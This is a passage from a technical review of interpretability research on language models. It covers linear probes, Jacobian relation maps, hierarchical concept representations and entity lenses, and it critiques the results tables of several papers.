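Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, properties of this kind hold either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none of them, though this guarantee does not extend to right angles. The theorem concerns final hidden states, while Valer and colleagues also look at earlier layers.

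Training the probe minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's distribution p and the probe's distribution q, which is Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)). It is zero if the distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. Suppose the model gives "past" 70%, "present" 20% and "future" 10%. A probe that gives 60%, 25% and 15% has a divergence of 0.02, and one that gives 37%, 35% and 28% has a divergence of 0.23. Both probes rank "past" first, as the model does, so comparing only top answers wouldn't distinguish them.

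A low divergence can also be trivial. If a model gives "opinion" a probability of 95% for every sentence, a probe can match it with b alone and ignore the sentence. Valer and colleagues detect this with a collapse score:

collapse = 1 − H(average distribution) + average H(distribution)

H is the entropy, scaled to be 1 when all answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. If the model gives the same distribution for every sentence, the two entropies cancel and the score is 1. If there are only two possible answers, and the model is certain of one for half the sentences and of the other for the rest, the average distribution is even and the score is 0.

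The data covered language (20 languages), tense, subjectivity and truthfulness, with 8,000 to 10,000 sentences each. Training used 80% of the sentences, and testing used the rest. The table gives results for the middle layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Agreement is the F1 score against the model's own top answers, where 1 is perfect. The shuffled probe was trained on states paired with answers from the wrong sentences.

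| Model and property | Agreement | Divergence | Divergence, shuffled | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, language | 0.98 | 0.06 | 2.04 | 0.46 |
| Llama, tense | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Llama, subjectivity | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Gemma, language | 0.62 | 2.19 | 6.16 | 0.22 |
| Gemma, tense | 0.95 | 0.23 | 1.70 | 0.05 |
| Gemma, subjectivity | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
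| Gemma, truthfulness | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

For tense, the probe agrees with both models' top answers equally well, but the stricter test shows a difference, with a divergence of about 0.02 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma. (Valer and colleagues attribute these figures to the middle layer in one place and to the final layer in another.) The difference arises partly because Gemma is usually more confident and its answers vary more between sentences. This makes them harder to match, and the shuffled probe also does worse on them. The probe's divergence is about 4% of the shuffled probe's for Llama and 14% for Gemma. By this measure, Gemma is still less linear, but the gap is much smaller than the raw figures suggest.

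Gemma's result for subjectivity means little because its answers hardly vary (collapse score 0.91) and the probe did no better than the shuffled probe.

Valer and colleagues also fitted Jacobian maps to the same four properties. The maps nearly matched the probe on truthfulness for Llama (0.90 against 0.94) and slightly beat it for Gemma (0.92 against 0.90). They reached only 0.20 on Llama's tense answers, where the probe reached 0.95. So a failed Jacobian map is not good evidence that the information is absent or non-linear. This also weakens the conclusion about CEOs.

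But the two methods don't measure quite the same thing. The Jacobian map used five examples and had to approximate the model's own computation, while the probe learned from thousands of sentences and only had to choose among 2 to 20 answers. Edits to hidden states support the Jacobian maps, but Valer and colleagues did not use their probe to make such edits. The two methods also needed different prompts, which changed the models' answers. With the Jacobian map's prompt, Llama was strongly biased towards answering "False" on subjectivity, and the map reached a divergence of 0.02 with an agreement of only 0.50.

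Agreement on language and tense was already high in early layers. Agreement on truthfulness in both models, and on subjectivity in Llama, rose towards the middle layers. In the last layers, agreement often fell, especially in Gemma.

The wording of the question had a modest effect in the middle layers. Agreement changed by at most 0.02 in either model depending on whether the question asked for true or false, valid or invalid, or yes or no, although Gemma's early layers were more sensitive. For the question about language, Llama's agreement ranged from 0.90 when the question was in Italian to 0.98 in English. Gemma's was 0.51 in Italian and Spanish, 0.62 in English and 0.65 in Chinese.

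## Linear maps from child to parent in hidden states

Hernandez and colleagues' data include a relation from an object to its broader class, with only ten possible answers. A full hierarchy is harder because it has several levels, and one word can have several correct answers. For example, a dragonfly is both an insect and an animal. Researchers met this problem in word vectors before they studied hierarchies in hidden states.

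### One matrix per cluster

*Learning Semantic Hierarchies via Word Embeddings* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2014) trained Skip-gram vectors on a Chinese encyclopedia of about 780 million words and compared the offsets between specific and general words. The offset from "prawn" to "shrimp" was close to the one from "goldfish" to "fish", and the offset from "carpenter" to "labourer" was close to the one from "clown" to "actor". But across all the training pairs, the offsets for animals and occupations formed separate clusters, so no single offset could fit both.

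Fu and colleagues therefore replaced the offset with a matrix Φ. They fitted Φ by regression to bring the product of Φ and a specific word's vector x as close as possible to the general word's vector y. On their development data, a single matrix did worse than several. The clusters alone don't explain why, since one matrix can give different groups different offsets. Suppose the first number in a word's vector is 1 for animals and 0 for occupations, and the second number is the reverse. A matrix can then add one offset multiplied by the first number and another multiplied by the second, so each group gets its own offset.

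But Φ maps each word to a single point, so it can't map "dragonfly" to both "insect" and "animal". The researchers therefore separated direct pairs, such as dragonfly and insect, from indirect ones, such as dragonfly and animal. They grouped the pairs in each set by their offsets and fitted one matrix per group. The best results came from 20 groups of direct pairs and 5 groups of indirect ones.

To decide whether y is a general term for x, the method finds the group whose average offset is nearest to y − x, applies that group's matrix to x, and accepts the pair if the result is close enough to y. It also accepts a pair if a third word links the two. The choice of matrix depends on y, so the method checks a proposed parent rather than computing one from x alone. This is a weaker kind of linearity than one affine map per relation.

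Two annotators labelled the test hierarchies by hand. The method found 68% of the is-a pairs, and 81% of the pairs it accepted were correct. Its F-score, which combines these two figures, was 73.7%. The best earlier method, which combined a thesaurus with Wikipedia's categories, scored 73.2%. When at least one word was missing from the thesaurus, the matrices combined with the thesaurus scored 60.6% and the earlier method 31.1%, so the matrices had learned something that applies to new words.

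The maps did badly when parent and child had nearly the same vector. The plant genus Aconitum and its family, Ranunculaceae, have a cosine similarity of 0.90, and the method missed the link. It found only 9.5% of the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8. *BigCilin* (2022), which describes an automatically built Chinese knowledge graph, uses the same approach. It gives the same reason for using several matrices, which is that different types of entities need different ones.

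### A separate map for each depth and domain

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues looked for such maps inside language models in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (April 2026). They used Chanin and colleagues' method of inverting a fitted affine map to get a vector for each object, here each parent concept, but they fitted a separate map for each level of the hierarchy and each subject area, or domain. For example, one map goes from cities to countries and another from countries to regions. This avoids the dragonfly problem, because each map has to reach only one level.

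The five domains were locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics. The method works with hidden states, so it can handle names that span several tokens, unlike Park, Choe and colleagues' method for output vectors. The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B.

Sakata and colleagues kept only facts that the model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. They then split each domain by its top-level branches. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. This split is demanding because the fitting data include none of the test cities or their countries, regions and continents.

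### From Cairo to Africa

Cairo is in Egypt, Egypt is in Northern Africa, and Northern Africa is in Africa. Each of these three steps needs its own map, fitted on eight examples from other continents.

The researchers compute a vector for Egypt even though they fitted W and b only on other places, such as France and Brazil. They take the model's hidden states for "Egypt" from prompts in which Egypt is the parent, apply the inverse map and scale the result to length 1, as Chanin and colleagues did.

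Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the city-to-country map doubles the first number and then adds b = (1, 0). If the state for "Egypt" is (1, 3) and the state for "Morocco" is (5, 0), subtracting b gives (0, 3) and (4, 0). Halving the first number gives (0, 3) and (2, 0), and scaling these to length 1 gives (0, 1) and (1, 0). If Cairo's state is (1, 2), its dot product is 2 with Egypt's vector and 1 with Morocco's, so the method correctly places Cairo in Egypt.

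For Llama 3.1 8B, the method got all three steps for Cairo right. It also placed Lionel Messi among soccer players, and soccer players among athletes. For the Chinese city of Leping, it chose India as the country but still got Eastern Asia and Asia right. The later steps evidently start from the true country, China, so an error in the first step doesn't affect them. For dolphins, the method correctly chose Cetacea, the order that includes whales, but then placed Cetacea among fish.

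A correct chain from Cairo to Africa therefore requires three separate computations to succeed. If each step succeeded independently 68% of the time, the average for locations in Llama 3.1 8B, about 31% of the chains would be entirely correct.

### Decoding and interventions

The researchers compared the map with the same two baselines that Chanin and colleagues used, the average state of a parent's children and a linear support vector machine. The latter can't predict a parent that is missing from its training data, so they added some of the test data. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Decoding is the share of children assigned to the right parent, and editing is the share of successful interventions.

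| Domain | Decoding, average state | Decoding, support vector machine | Decoding, map | Editing, average state | Editing, support vector machine | Editing, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 40% | 54% | 68% | 42% | 58% | 68% |
| Research topics | 27% | 32% | 52% | 5% | 20% | 33% |
| Persons | 53% | 64% | 89% | 10% | 32% | 64% |
| Organisations | 36% | 71% | 93% | 7% | 35% | 57% |
| Organisms | 42% | 54% | 72% | 18% | 28% | 57% |

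The map did best in every domain, even though the support vector machine was trained on some of the test data. But the map also had an advantage, because it used the model's state for the parent's name and neither baseline did. The states for "Egypt" and "Cairo" may already be similar, since many of the model's training texts mention both. A useful control would be to use the parent's state as its vector, without any map. If this did nearly as well, the decoding scores would be little evidence of an affine relation between child and parent.

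The averages also give equal weight to every level. The step from region to continent therefore counts as much as the step from city to country, even though the filtered location data for Llama 3.1 8B contained only 22 regions, compared with 25,037 places at the bottom level. The region-to-continent step is also easier, because a random choice among five continents is right at least 20% of the time. The researchers correct for chance in a separate comparison of the levels, but not in these averages.

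They searched for the layers and the number of directions in the inverse that gave the best average of the decoding and editing scores. The scores are therefore close to the method's best, and probably higher than they would be with settings fixed in advance.

Research topics were the weakest domain. Filtering for Llama 3.1 8B kept 90% of the places at the bottom level but only 44% of the research topics, so the model's own answers often differed from the official classification. That classification puts computer science under physical sciences, for example, whereas the map predicted social sciences. Some of the retained topics may also have been answered correctly by chance. If the model reliably answered 30% of the questions and picked at random from five options for the rest, it would get 44% right, and about a third of those correct answers would be due to chance.

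But guessing probably doesn't explain the low scores. Sakata and colleagues repeated the test using only facts that all four models had answered correctly, where lucky guesses should be rarer. Decoding of research topics in Llama 3.1 8B stayed almost the same, at 53%, and editing success fell to 12%. The relation between a topic and its field may be less linear, or the field may depend on parts of the topic's name that its last token doesn't capture well.

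Filtering out facts that the model gets wrong makes sense, because an edit can't show how a model uses a fact it doesn't have. But the scores then describe how the model encodes facts it gets right, not how much of each hierarchy it has learned.

### What an edit at every layer can show

To change a child's parent, the researchers swap the old parent's vector for the new one's and judge success by the same test as Chanin and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 8B, such edits made the model identify Hank Aaron as a soccer player instead of a baseball player and place the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan. An attempt to make it identify LeBron James as a tennis player failed, and the model still answered "Basketball player".

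Chanin and colleagues make this change at every layer because attention can otherwise bypass it. If they changed only a late layer, attention would already have carried information from the unedited states in earlier layers to later words in the prompt.

However, the total change can be large. Chanin and colleagues tested strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005 and found that 0.075 worked well for Llama-2-7B. At this strength, each vector is 7.5% as long as the current state. If the old and new vectors are perpendicular, they change the state by about 11% of its length at each layer. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the changes build up. After ten layers, the total change could be about as long as the original state, unless the layers in between counteract it.

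For Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues fitted the vectors to states from layer 12 but added them at all 32 layers. A successful edit therefore shows that these directions can change the model's answer, but not that the model normally uses them to determine the parent at layer 12 or any other particular layer.

Editing was particularly weak in Qwen3 14B, where it worked for only 28% of persons and 12% of organisms. From such results, the researchers suggest that the representations which influence this model's predictions may not be linear. Their own additional results point to the prompt instead. The main experiments used multiple-choice prompts, which include the correct parent's name among the options. When the researchers switched to prompts for the model to complete, such as "Cairo is part of" after five examples, editing worked far more often:

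| Domain, Qwen3 14B | Multiple choice, average state | Multiple choice, map | Completion, average state | Completion, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 55% | 53% | 79% | 71% |
| Research topics | 17% | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Persons | 19% | 28% | 68% | 78% |
| Organisations | 50% | 58% | 55% | 75% |
| Organisms | 15% | 12% | 54% | 47% |

So Qwen3 14B does respond to these vectors in a suitable prompt. The table also weakens the case for the map, because the average of the children's states did better than the map for locations and organisms with both kinds of prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, the map still did better with completion prompts, but the average state improved from 10% to 70% for persons, compared with 92% for the map. The prompt therefore accounts for much of the average state's poor performance in the main results.

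### About 200 dimensions, not one direction

The scores peaked when the inverse kept roughly 150 to 250 of W's directions, in models whose hidden states have 3,072 to 5,120 numbers. Sakata and colleagues conclude that hierarchical information lies in a relatively low-dimensional subspace. For Llama 3.1 8B, they kept 160 directions, or about 4% of the total.

This number describes the inverse, not the parent vectors. The location data contain 22 regions, so the region vectors span at most 22 dimensions, however many directions the inverse keeps. The peak reflects a balance between losing useful directions and amplifying noise, so it doesn't measure how many dimensions the model needs for a hierarchy.

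Still, the result differs from the claim that a concept is a direction. Each parent has one direction in this account, and moving along it should make that parent more likely. But no single direction takes every child to its parent, just as no single offset worked for Fu and colleagues. The map needs many directions to distinguish the parents.

### Decoding transfers between domains, editing mostly doesn't

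If the maps captured a general rule for going from child to parent, a map fitted on persons should also work for locations. In Llama 3.1 8B, when a map fitted on one domain was applied to another, decoding stayed fairly accurate for many pairs of domains, but editing success dropped sharply and was close to zero for some pairs.

The two results are compatible because an edit needs a vector that later layers respond to in the right way, while decoding Cairo correctly only requires Egypt's vector to have a larger dot product with Cairo's state than the other countries' vectors do. The wrong map can meet the decoding requirement if it preserves some of the resemblance between the states for "Cairo" and "Egypt", even if Egypt's vector also contains much that doesn't affect the answer.

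The failures also show that the successful edits depend on the particular directions of the vectors, not just on the size of the change. The vectors from the wrong domain have the same length as those from the right one, so if the large disturbance from editing at every layer were enough to change the answer, they should have worked too.

Sakata and colleagues also compared the directions in the subject's state that each map responds to most strongly. They measured overlap as Nava and Wyart did, with 1 for subspaces that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. The overlap was consistently lower between domains than within them. This fits the separate clusters that Fu and colleagues found for animals and occupations, although those clusters emerged from the offsets, whereas Sakata and colleagues chose their domains in advance.

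### Do different hierarchies have the same shape?

Sakata and colleagues argue that the hierarchies have a similar shape even though they occupy different subspaces. When they plotted the parent vectors for locations, those under Africa and those under Asia formed separate groups. Within each group, the two main axes often separated the levels of the hierarchy.

The separation of levels is weak evidence, because vectors at different levels come from different maps. The vector for "part of Egypt" comes from the city-to-country map, and the vector for "part of Northern Africa" from the country-to-region map. Different values of W and b could separate the levels even if the model's states for countries and regions were not separate.

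To compare sets of points numerically, the researchers used persistent homology, a method from topology that doesn't require matching the points of one set to those of another. It grows a ball around each point and records the radii at which groups of balls merge and loops appear or disappear. The distance between two sets depends on how much one record must change to match the other. The average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews and questions about programming.

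The two sets of points were processed differently. The points for the hierarchies are parent vectors, which have gone through the low-rank inverse and averaging, while the points for ordinary text are hidden states taken directly from the model. The measure also depends on scale. Three points on a line at 0, 1 and 3 merge at radii of 0.5 and 1, and doubling their spacing to 0, 2 and 6 doubles those radii to 1 and 2. Some or all of the gap between 1.88 and 4.87 could therefore come from the processing.

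A fairer control would apply the same steps to invented categories, as in the tests of the right angles that Park, Choe and colleagues reported. Without such a control, the result shows that the five sets of parent vectors are similar, but not that they are similar because they represent hierarchies.

### Recovering distances in WordNet

A map from child to parent uses one link of a hierarchy at a time. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether hidden states reflect the distances between all nouns in WordNet. Nava and Wyart cite it and Fu and Sakata's work as evidence that hierarchies form in models without special training for them.

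Orhan and colleagues trained a linear probe that reduces each noun's hidden state to 200 numbers. The squared distance between two nouns in this smaller space should equal the number of WordNet links between them. They square the distance because the result counts the links if each link adds a perpendicular step of length 1. For example, if "animal" is (0, 0, 0), "mammal" is (1, 0, 0), "dog" is (1, 1, 0) and "bird" is (0, 0, 1), the difference between "dog" and "bird" is (1, 1, −1). Its squared length is 3, the number of links from "dog" through "mammal" and "animal" to "bird".

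Fitting a tree perfectly takes one dimension per link, so 200 dimensions can only approximate a hierarchy of about 35,000 nouns. For pairs of held-out nouns, the correlation between true and predicted distances reached 0.29 in Pythia 1.4B and 0.41 in Llama 2 13B. Orhan and colleagues call this a rank correlation in their methods but an ordinary correlation in their results table. If it is an ordinary correlation, 0.41 means that the probe accounts for about 17% of the variation in distance. The hidden states therefore encode some of WordNet's structure linearly, but the probe is far from recovering the whole graph.

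The split was also easier than Sakata and colleagues'. Orhan and colleagues held out about 20% of each WordNet category for testing, so the probe had usually been trained on close relatives of the test words.

Some of the correlation may come from the form of the words rather than their meanings. Orhan and colleagues ran the same test on speech models. A model trained only on French speech scored 0.126 on spoken English nouns, close to the 0.147 of a same-sized model trained on English. They attribute most of these scores to sound, since "dog" and "hunting dog" are neighbours in WordNet and share a word. A text model could use the shared word in the same way. But Llama's score is much higher, and all the models scored best in their middle layers, which suggests that the text models compute part of the structure rather than taking all of it from the tokens.

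Orhan and colleagues acknowledge that exact distances may be too strict a target, because the distance between "dog" and "river" matters less than the one between "dog" and "cat". A second probe, trained only to place linked words closer together than unlinked ones, was better at recovering which words are neighbours. They did not use either probe to edit hidden states, so their results don't show whether the models use these distances.

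They also checked whether broad categories form earlier in training than narrow ones, as Nava and Wyart's theory predicts for word2vec-like models. The split between groups of mammals, such as primates and rodents, came no earlier than the split between dogs and cats among the carnivores. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the test seems to have used a speech model, and the speech models had learned little about what nouns mean.

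## Whether a fitted map captures the relation or a property of the entity

A map that takes France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo could work for two reasons. It may have captured the relation, so that the matrix computes the capital from the country. Or the state for "France" may already favour "Paris", along with other words connected with France, and the map only reads out "Paris". The two explanations lead to different predictions about relations that nobody has fitted yet.

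The attribute seems to be in the state before the prompt names a relation. When Hernandez and colleagues applied their fitted maps to states from prompts that contained only the subject's name, the maps worked about as well as before. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that linear probes, trained separately for each relation, could read answers from the states of new subjects in five language models. But both methods required fitting a map or probe to each relation, so neither result settles how much the map itself contributes.

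### Applying each map to other relations

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. If the map from landmarks to countries also takes "sushi" to Japan, it has captured something broader than where landmarks are. For the 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues collected, the result is a 47 × 47 table of scores, with each map's score on its own relation along the diagonal.

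Christ and colleagues call these scores faithfulness, but they compare the map's prediction with the first token of the true object, not with the model's prediction.

Most maps did best on their own relation, but several scores on other relations were above 0.7. Christ and colleagues then extended the set to 79 relations, adding many that shared a property with others, such as the country of an ethnic group or of an electoral commissioner. In GPT-J, maps for country relations worked on one another's subjects, as did maps for antonym relations. Scores between groups with nothing in common were zero. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B showed the same pattern. They conclude that a map extracts a coarse property, such as "country of X", rather than a particular relation.

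The relations did not always group as expected. None of the age maps, such as sheep to lamb or intern to young, worked for the other age relations. The gender relations split into two blocks, one for roles (occupations, degrees and characteristics) and one for named people such as authors and athletes. So whether a map works for another relation can depend on the kind of subject as well as the property.

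### Other ways to get a high score

The gender maps for roles scored around 0.65 on one another's relations, and the occupation map even scored higher than the characteristic map on the characteristic relation's own subjects. This is weak evidence because there are only two possible answers. If 65% of the answers in each relation are "man", a map that always outputs "man" would produce the same block pattern, scoring 0.65 on all of these relations and zero on countries. The split between roles and names is harder to explain this way, unless the two groups have different default answers.

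Repeating a default answer can't explain the success of fitted maps in general. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted maps for 28 relations by regression and tested them on held-out subjects in four models. They warn that a map can look faithful when it and the model keep repeating the same token. On average, their maps matched the model's answer 53 to 56% of the time, compared with about 20% for a baseline that always gives the model's most common answer. Christ and colleagues give no such baseline for their cross-scores.

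Two relations can also share answers. Rohweder and colleagues found that 9 of the 18 countries that appear under both "capital" and "largest city" have the same answer for both. A perfect map for capitals would therefore score 50% on the largest cities of these countries without capturing any broader property.

First-token scoring creates further matches. The map from a word to its first letter worked well for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective, so copying the word is enough. Copying also explains the block containing theorems named after mathematicians and chips made by companies, since the name often includes the answer. The country block is the most convincing, because landmarks, foods and cities are very different subjects and there are many possible answers.

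### Compressing 47 maps

Christ and colleagues also found that the maps take far less storage than their size suggests. Each matrix for GPT-J has 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, so a stack of 47 has 788 million. Such a stack is an order-3 tensor, a table with three indices (input, output and relation) where a matrix has two. The researchers replaced it with a small network that builds every relation's matrix from shared parts. With the indices written out as a sum of matrices, their simpler design is

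W = P (a₁T₁ + a₂T₂ + … + aₘTₘ) Q

Q shrinks the subject's state to a short vector, and P expands the result to full length. All relations share the small matrices T₁ to Tₘ and differ only in the weights a₁ to aₘ, which the network computes by multiplying the model's vector for the relation by a third matrix. The researchers append a 1 to the subject's state to include b.

One of the sizes tested has eight small 100 × 100 matrices, which hold 80,000 numbers in total. P and Q have 409,600 numbers each and the matrix for the weights has 32,768, so the whole network has about 932,000. Networks with fewer than a million numbers were more accurate than the 47 Jacobian maps, which averaged 0.41.

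This result is less remarkable than it sounds because the networks learned from the true answers in the whole dataset, while each Jacobian map used eight examples. The formula for the Jacobian maps also omits β, even though β had made the original maps more faithful. The 47 relations contain about 11,000 facts, so a million numbers is still about 90 per fact. The networks didn't simply memorise the facts, though. When the researchers gave each subject and object a fixed random vector, small networks could not even learn the training data.

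A fairer comparison is with 47 separate low-rank matrices trained in the same way. To roughly match the shared network's parameter count, each matrix could only have rank 2, so its output could vary in only two directions. The shared network did much better. Since most of the 47 maps did not work for one another's relations, the reduction in parameters can't come mainly from near-duplicate maps. The maps seem to share many input and output directions even when the relations differ, but this doesn't favour the property explanation in particular.

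### New subjects and new relations

Fitting known facts is easier than predicting new ones. For the extended set, Christ and colleagues trained the networks on three quarters of the subjects and tested them on the rest. The networks scored 0.42 on average, compared with 0.30 for a baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the relation's most common answer. They beat this baseline in 49 of the 79 relations, equalled it in 8 and did worse in 22.

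They then withheld whole relations, so that the network had to build a map from the relation's vector alone. Its maps beat always guessing the most common answer in 15 of 20 relations, and beat the Jacobian maps in 12. But it succeeded only when the training data contained a relation so similar that the two maps were practically interchangeable. The property explanation predicts this, because a network that has learned a map for "country of X" can reuse it for another country relation but can't derive a map for a property that was not in its training data.

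Arithmetic gave a very different result. The researchers used 50 relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3", and again withheld a quarter of them. The network scored 0.96 on the withheld relations, averaged over three random seeds, and 0.99 on the others. It can't have reached these scores by giving each number one fixed answer, because the correct answer for 13 is 19 under "number plus 6" and 10 under "number minus 3".

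Geometry may explain the difference. If numbers lie along a line, all additions can share one matrix, and only b has to change, in proportion to the number added. A network that has learned "plus 6" and "plus 8" can then interpolate "plus 7". "Capital of" and "currency of" don't lie on such a scale. When the relation vectors were random instead of meaningful, the network still learned the training facts but did much worse on held-out pairs.

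### Predicting the fit without naming the relation

Rohweder and colleagues tested the idea that a map mostly reads out what an entity's state already favours. They built a readout for each type of entity, which they call an entity lens. It uses the same kind of Jacobian as a fitted map, but takes it from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with an entity's name in place of the brackets. The reference entities sᵢ are of the same type as the subject:

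lens(s) = mean Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

This is like the correction term in the fitted map, without the average final state. Multiplying the result by the output vectors ranks the whole vocabulary for each entity. A relation's score is the median rank of the model's own answer across subjects. The lens is estimated without any relation or answers, and the answers are used only for scoring.

Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, relations whose answers ranked higher tended to have more faithful maps, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The table shows some of these relations, with median ranks converted from the published logarithmic scores.

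| Relation | Distinct answers | Median rank of the answer | Faithfulness of the fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| city to country | 21 | 3 | 89% |
| country to capital | 24 | 7 | 88% |
| athlete to sport | 5 | 17 | 95% |
| landmark to continent | 5 | 270 | 92% |
| person to father | 968 | 5,100 | 7% |
| person to mother | 962 | 15,000 | 7% |
| person to university | 69 | 24,000 | 59% |
| company to CEO | 287 | 32,000 | 5% |

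Controlling for the average number of subjects per answer, which was only weakly related to faithfulness, raised the correlation to 0.76. This is evidence against the explanation that the correlation arises because relations with few answers are easy for both methods. Controlling for how common the answer tokens are also gave 0.76, and controlling for both gave 0.78. Leaving out one type of entity at a time gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.80.

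The published scores also give a correlation of about 0.79 among the 11 relations about people, so the pattern doesn't just reflect differences between kinds of subject, such as famous countries and obscure companies. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linear decodability is largely a property of what the subject's state contains and not of the relation. This overstates the contrast, because the relation determines which answer to look up. An athlete's state favours the name of the sport much more than the name of the athlete's mother, and that difference depends on both the subject and the relations.

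The result is also somewhat fragile. The correlation would have been 0.42 without a correction to the two relations about presidents' birth and election years, where the first token was only a space. In the six other models tested, the correlation ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, the original prompt gave only 0.34. The researchers then noticed unusually large states at the first position and added a line break before the prompt, which raised the correlation to 0.66. Simply multiplying the state by the output vectors gave 0.79 in that model, so the general idea seems sounder than this particular lens.

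For each relation, the researchers tried 36 combinations of layer and β on the same subjects they used for scoring, which probably inflates faithfulness most for small relations, such as those with only 24 countries. The lens used layer 17 for every relation, so its layer was not tuned to each one, although layer 17 was also the most common best layer for the fitted maps.

The choice of reference entities matters too, because the subtraction removes whatever they share with the subject. For 61 French speakers, the median rank of "French" was 47 when the eight references spoke other languages and 665 when they spoke French. Without the subtraction, the median ranks were 64 and 55. The lens without the subtraction predicted faithfulness about as well, with a correlation of 0.77 in OLMo-3.

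### Few answers, many answers and shared first tokens

The lens predicts a map's faithfulness poorly for relations with very few or very many answers. The maps for continents, universities and the gender of names were 24 to 29 percentage points more faithful than the lens predicted. Rohweder and colleagues explain that a map choosing among a handful of answers can be right even if the answer isn't prominent for the subject. For example, a landmark may not be known for being in Asia, but the map only has to choose among the five continents in the data.

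Universities and gender are not good examples of this, though, because their scores don't show that the fitted map used any information about the subject. The model's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people, so a map that always gave "University" would match it 59% of the time, the same as the fitted map. For the 19 names, the fitted map scored 53%, about what a map would get by giving every name the same gender.

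The maps for fathers, mothers and CEOs were 26 to 38 points less faithful than predicted. In these relations, almost every subject has a different answer, so a map can't gain much by getting only the general type of answer right.

Lu and colleagues also had to allow for the number of answers when they asked four models about 200 invented subjects for each of 15 relations. The more linear the relation was for real entities, the more often the models gave an answer instead of declining, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. For example, one model answered that "Tedoso Hall" is in the United States. A model can't have stored the country of an invented building, so the answer must come from a default for the relation or from the form of the name.

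Linear relations also tend to have a few common answers, which are easy to guess. Lu and colleagues therefore controlled for six measures of how the true answers are distributed. The link with linearity stayed significant for five, but not for the effective number of answers, which gives less weight to rare answers than to common ones. So the number of answers may account for much of the effect.

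If prominence in the entity's state explains why a map works, it should also predict which individual facts the map gets right, but it does so only weakly. Within a relation, the correlation between the answer's rank under the lens and its rank under the map ranged from −0.40 to 0.66, with a median of 0.24. Rohweder and colleagues blame the data and give some striking examples. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top words from the lens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", they included "machining", because CNC also stands for computerised machine tools. Such mix-ups, together with "University", could explain the lowest correlations, but it is less clear that they explain the low median.

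### Averaging or cleaning the entity's vector

An entity's state contains information about its name as well as its attributes, and it can contain one without the other. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a vector that prompts a model to write out an entity's full name from a single hidden state. (They call one application of this method the Entity Lens, but it is unrelated to the lens above.) Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, reproduced up to 65% of names exactly from the state at the name's last token, but only 9% of random three-token sequences.

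Averaging the states of all the tokens in an entity's name made the name easier to recover, as did "cleaning" the state with an affine map trained for that purpose. But both changes made a linear map from landmarks to countries less accurate. With the unaltered last-token state, a map trained on 50 landmarks gave the country's complete name for 74% of the test landmarks. Morand and colleagues conclude that averaging and cleaning lose information about how the entity relates to others.

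This fits the idea that the map extracts attributes the model has added at the last token, since a map that relied mainly on the name's spelling should have benefited from the same changes. The score for complete names also shows that, at least for countries, linear maps don't succeed only because of first-token scoring.

### Swapping parts of two maps

Rohweder and colleagues also tested which part of a fitted map carries the relation. They combined the fixed vector b of one relation with the matrix W of another and counted how often the result still gave the right answer for the first relation. They tested one pair of relations on the 22 countries described earlier, whose capital isn't their largest city, so one answer can't be right for both relations. They tested the other pair on 24 athletes.

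| Relation | Own W | W from the paired relation | W from "{} is known for" | b alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| country to capital | 12 of 22 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| country to largest city | 12 of 22 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| athlete to position | 19 of 24 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| athlete to sport | 22 of 24 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The b for capitals produced as many correct capitals with the W for largest cities as with its own W. So much of the difference between the two relations is in b, even though b alone produces no correct capitals. For example, suppose Ws gives Canberra and Sydney a score of 5 each for Australia, and Ottawa and Toronto 5 each for Canada, with 0 for the other country's cities. If b adds 1 to every capital, the map gives Canberra for Australia and Ottawa for Canada. If b adds 1 to every largest city instead, the map gives Sydney and Toronto. Without Ws, the b for capitals would score Canberra and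 Ottawa equally for either country.

But the matrix is not completely interchangeable. With a W from a prompt about currencies, the map got only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities right, and the W from the neutral prompt did about as badly. The paired relations are also very similar. For example, both country relations have cities as answers, so their matrices may need to extract nearly the same information. The numbers are small, and the researchers chose β = 3 after seeing an earlier version of the test that used the same athletes and some of the same countries.

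### What to expect from a new relation

Suppose a researcher wants to fit two maps, one from footballers to the country they play for and one from footballers to their first coach. If a map captures a relation, each relation needs its own map, and the map's success depends on how the model computes that relation. If a map instead reads out what the entity's state already makes likely, the country map should work and the coach map should fail, and the prompt "{} is known for" should show this in advance. In that case, a map fitted for another country relation might also work for footballers without refitting.

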